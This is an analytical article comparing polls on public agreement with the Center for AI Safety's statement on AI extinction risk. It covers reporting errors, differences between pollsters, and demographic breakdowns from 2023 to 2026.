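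The release wrongly gives 7.9% as the share of disagreeing respondents who thought AI was not yet a threat. Rethink Priorities reported 21.6% in the follow-up study, or about 74 of the 342 people. The 7.9%, about 27 people, is the share who gave that reason and also said that other problems mattered more. The layout of the study probably caused the error. Its overview introduces the "Not yet" theme without a percentage, the next sentence contains the 7.9%, and the correct figure appears much further down.

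The error makes the objection about timing look rarer than the belief that people can control AI (8.8%), when it was almost as common as the denial that AI would cause extinction (23.4%). Anyone relying on the release would underestimate how many people objected only to the timing, and those people seem the most likely to change their minds as AI advances.

### Misreadings on the forum

Will Howard, who picked the follow-up study as a recommended post on the forum, made a different mistake. On 8 September 2023 Howard expressed surprise that only 23% of people disbelieved that AI was an extinction-level risk. Moss replied the next day that the 23% covered only people who had disagreed with the statement. If the same percentage applied to the 26% of adults who disagreed in June, that would be about 6% of all adults (0.234 × 26).

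But that 6% isn't the share of doubters either because, as Moss pointed out, some people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may give another reason for disagreeing, or even agree with the statement. Moss referred Howard to the June poll's direct question about probability, where around 30% put the chance of extinction at 0 to 4%, including the 13% who answered exactly zero. The number of people who "disbelieve" therefore depends on how small a chance counts as disbelief.

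Another reader cited two polls as showing that 44% of Americans in 2015 and 55% in early 2023 considered AI an existential threat. Moss objected that Monmouth University, the source of the 55% figure, had asked how worried people were about such a threat, not whether they believed in it.

Readers also argued about the statement's wording. One thought its biggest problem was probably that it left out climate change, because people on the left might feel the signers were ignoring a more obvious danger. Another guessed that including climate change would put off people on both the right and left. Moss answered that nobody knew the size or even the direction of the effect, although an experiment would be cheap.

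### Who cited the poll

AI Impacts made the most thorough use of the June poll. Its list of US surveys gives the date, the sample size, the full statement, the results for both "agree" and "support", and the warning about a possible agenda. It does not mention that respondents came from an opt-in panel, and it reports the median estimate of the chance of extinction, 15%, but not the most common answer, 1%.

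AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review based on about 28 surveys from that year, summarized the finding as "Most people agree with the CAIS statement", without giving a percentage or naming a pollster. Three polls on the AI Impacts list, including Rethink Priorities' own, support that sentence. In a footnote, the review calls one of the other two pollsters an advocacy organization and adds that Rethink Priorities, Public First and Data for Progress "may have agendas too".

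AI Impacts was much more skeptical of the 15% median. In March 2023, the polling company Public First had found a median of 1% when it asked about extinction from AI within a hundred years. The answer options probably explain much of the gap, since Public First offered six choices, of which 1% was the third lowest, while Rethink Priorities asked people for a percentage. The review concludes that true attitudes "must be much lower than 15%", because people consider several other risks bigger. This is a good reason to distrust the median, but not the 59% agreement figure, since people can agree with the statement without giving a high estimate.

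Other citations are few, and some are careless. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) cites the June poll, among other sources, to argue that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about extinction are not two opposed camps. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, recommends the follow-up study as a guide to the framings "AI researchers and observers prefer", although the respondents were ordinary US adults. It also says the leading objection was that other AI-related concerns should come first, when people had mostly named climate change, war and pandemics. The site rates the study four out of five for credibility, but it bases that score on the publisher, so the score doesn't show whether the site's summary is accurate.

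The press seems to have paid little attention to the June poll, which Rethink Priorities had published in a technical report on a specialist forum. A poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for caution on AI, got more coverage. AIPI commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023 and used the results to announce its launch. It wrote in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI offered journalists quotable lines and a bipartisan angle, and national outlets covered the poll, including The Hill in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* and the Washington Examiner in *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*.

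The coverage repeated the confusion that Moss had criticized on the forum. AIPI announced that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and The Hill wrote that they "thought" so. According to the AI Impacts list, the question was about concern, and the 76% combines 24% who were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. The Washington Examiner's word, "worried", was closer to the question. AIPI's release gives both 83% and 86% as the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The detailed results on AI Impacts' list add up to 86%.

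### Other polls with the same sentence

In AIPI's survey, 70% of voters agreed with the CAIS statement. YouGov had already asked about the statement in its own survey on 1–5 June, which overlapped with the June poll. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), 55% of adult citizens agreed with it.

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used the sentence that October in its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, shortly before the UK hosted an international summit on the subject. The survey covered nine countries, including the United States, and agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. The published summary doesn't give a separate result for the 1,126 Americans, but it must lie within that range, so below the June poll's 59%. The summary quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". This may be a copying error, and people taking a survey about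 AI would probably have understood the sentence the same way with or without those words.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of students agreed with the statement. Almost everyone agreed with it at the Harvard book talk that Kestin and Soares studied in 2026.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Agreed | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
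| June poll | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% | 26% disagreed, 12% neutral |
| YouGov | 1–5 June 2023 | 2,000 US adult citizens | 55% | 18% disagreed, 27% not sure |
| AIPI | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% | 11% disagreed |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 9–13 October 2023 | About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | 40% to 56% | At most 13% disagreed |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% | Five-point scale with a neutral option |
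| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard book talk | 93% before, 96% after | Five-point scale |

An Australian survey from early 2024 doesn't belong in the table because its wording was different. The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reports agreement that preventing "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI should be a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. More events count as catastrophes than as extinction, which makes the claim easier to accept, but "on par with" is a stronger claim than "alongside", the wording in the Center for AI Safety's statement.

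### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from people who took neither side. A fairer comparison leaves them out:

agreement among those who took a side = agree ÷ (agree + disagree)

Among respondents who took a side, 69% agreed in the June poll (59 ÷ 85), 75% in YouGov's and 86% in AIPI's. In the UK government's survey, agreement was lowest in Germany, at 40%, but no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 75% of Germans who took a side agreed (40 ÷ 53). The June poll's share is the lowest of these national samples. Among all respondents, it found more agreement than YouGov did in the same week, but also considerably more disagreement.

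The difference in panels is a likelier reason than the answer options for the low share of undecided people in Rethink Priorities' June poll. Only about 15% neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 27% in YouGov's poll, even though Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which should have drawn more people away from both sides. YouGov offered only two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and "Not sure". Rethink Priorities used Prolific, whose members were unusually familiar with AI in later research and may have been readier to give an opinion. YouGov's questionnaire was also much longer, with 61 questions by its own count, including unpublished ones, and tired respondents may have chosen "Not sure" more often.

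The gap between YouGov's 55% and AIPI's 70% is harder to explain, because YouGov conducted both surveys only six weeks apart. AIPI reported on voters, while YouGov's own survey reported on all adult citizens. In that June survey, 61% of people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 agreed with the statement, as did 56% of those who voted for Donald Trump, or about 59% of the two groups combined. The choice of population might therefore explain four of the 15 points. The stated margins of error, 2.6 points for YouGov and 3.3 for AIPI, are too small to explain the other 11.

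Question order may explain part of the remaining difference. AIPI's survey also asked about hacking, accidental catastrophes and a threat to the human race, and respondents read brief arguments before several of its questions. If some of this came before the CAIS statement, respondents would already have been thinking about dangers when they read it. The published YouGov questions that came before the statement were mainly about jobs, schools and AI-generated images, but the withheld questions could have been anywhere in the survey.

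But AIPI's respondents weren't more cautious on every question. 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, while 56% in YouGov's June survey supported a six-month pause on some kinds of development. The comparison is rough because a legally enforced pause is a stronger measure, but it gives some reason to doubt that AIPI just had a more alarmed sample.

The low Harvard result fits the age pattern in the national polls, where young adults agreed least. Hirabayashi and colleagues received 326 responses and kept the 273 that passed a reading check. Computer science students were overrepresented, but this probably raised agreement, because the 98 students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree than the other 175 (p = 0.005). In free-text answers about their biggest concerns, 44 students mentioned job losses and only nine mentioned extinction. In their abstract,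 Hirabayashi and colleagues paraphrased the statement as calling for "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war, which is stronger than what students had agreed to.

Kestin and Soares used AIPI's 70% as their national benchmark, which makes their audience look less unusual than it was. Agreement before the talk was 23 points above AIPI's figure, but 34 points above the June poll's and 38 above YouGov's. They acknowledge that differences in population, timing and context limit the comparison. They also note that the gap is consistent with rising public concern as AI has advanced, but an audience that chose to attend a talk on AI and extinction would probably have agreed in 2023 too.

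### Party, age and gender in YouGov's tables

YouGov ran a survey on the CAIS statement over the same days in June 2023 as Rethink Priorities. It reported how each party answered, which Rethink Priorities did not.

| Group in YouGov's survey | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Independents | 54% | 15% | 32% |
| Republicans | 54% | 21% | 26% |
| Aged 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 27% |
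| Aged 65 and over | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| Men | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| Women | 50% | 18% | 33% |

Democrats and Republicans gave YouGov almost identical answers. The sample included 705 Democrats and 523 Republicans, so the poll could have missed a gap of a few points, but probably not a large one. The June poll probably had no large party gap either. Democrats' greater concern in the 2025 Pulse survey may therefore have developed later, or may be due to that survey's different wording.

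As in the June poll, disagreement was most common among the young. Unlike Rethink Priorities, YouGov did not find majority agreement in its youngest group, partly because so many people were unsure. Opinion still differed by age among those who took a side, with 68% of people under 30 agreeing, compared with 82% of those aged 65 and over.

Men and women differed mainly in how sure they were. Overall, 60% of men and 50% of women agreed with the statement. Among those who took a side, the shares were about 75% and 74%, so the overall gap does not mean that women were more opposed.

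### Polls in 2026

All the national US results compared here for the statement's exact wording date from 2023. Quinnipiac University asked a different question in September 2026, and 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The question did not cover whether reducing the danger should be a global priority, or compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The 73% also can't show by itself whether concern has grown. It is 18 points higher than the 55% Monmouth found worried about a threat to the human race in January 2023, but three points lower than the 76% AIPI found concerned that July. Monmouth's results are better evidence of a trend, because Monmouth had asked some of the same questions in 2015, when 44% were worried.

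Pollsters rarely repeat questions of this kind. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the critical gaps in research on public attitudes to AI, and warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. To find out whether agreement with the CAIS statement has risen since 2023, a pollster would need to ask about it again in the same words, with the same answer options and the same kind of sample.
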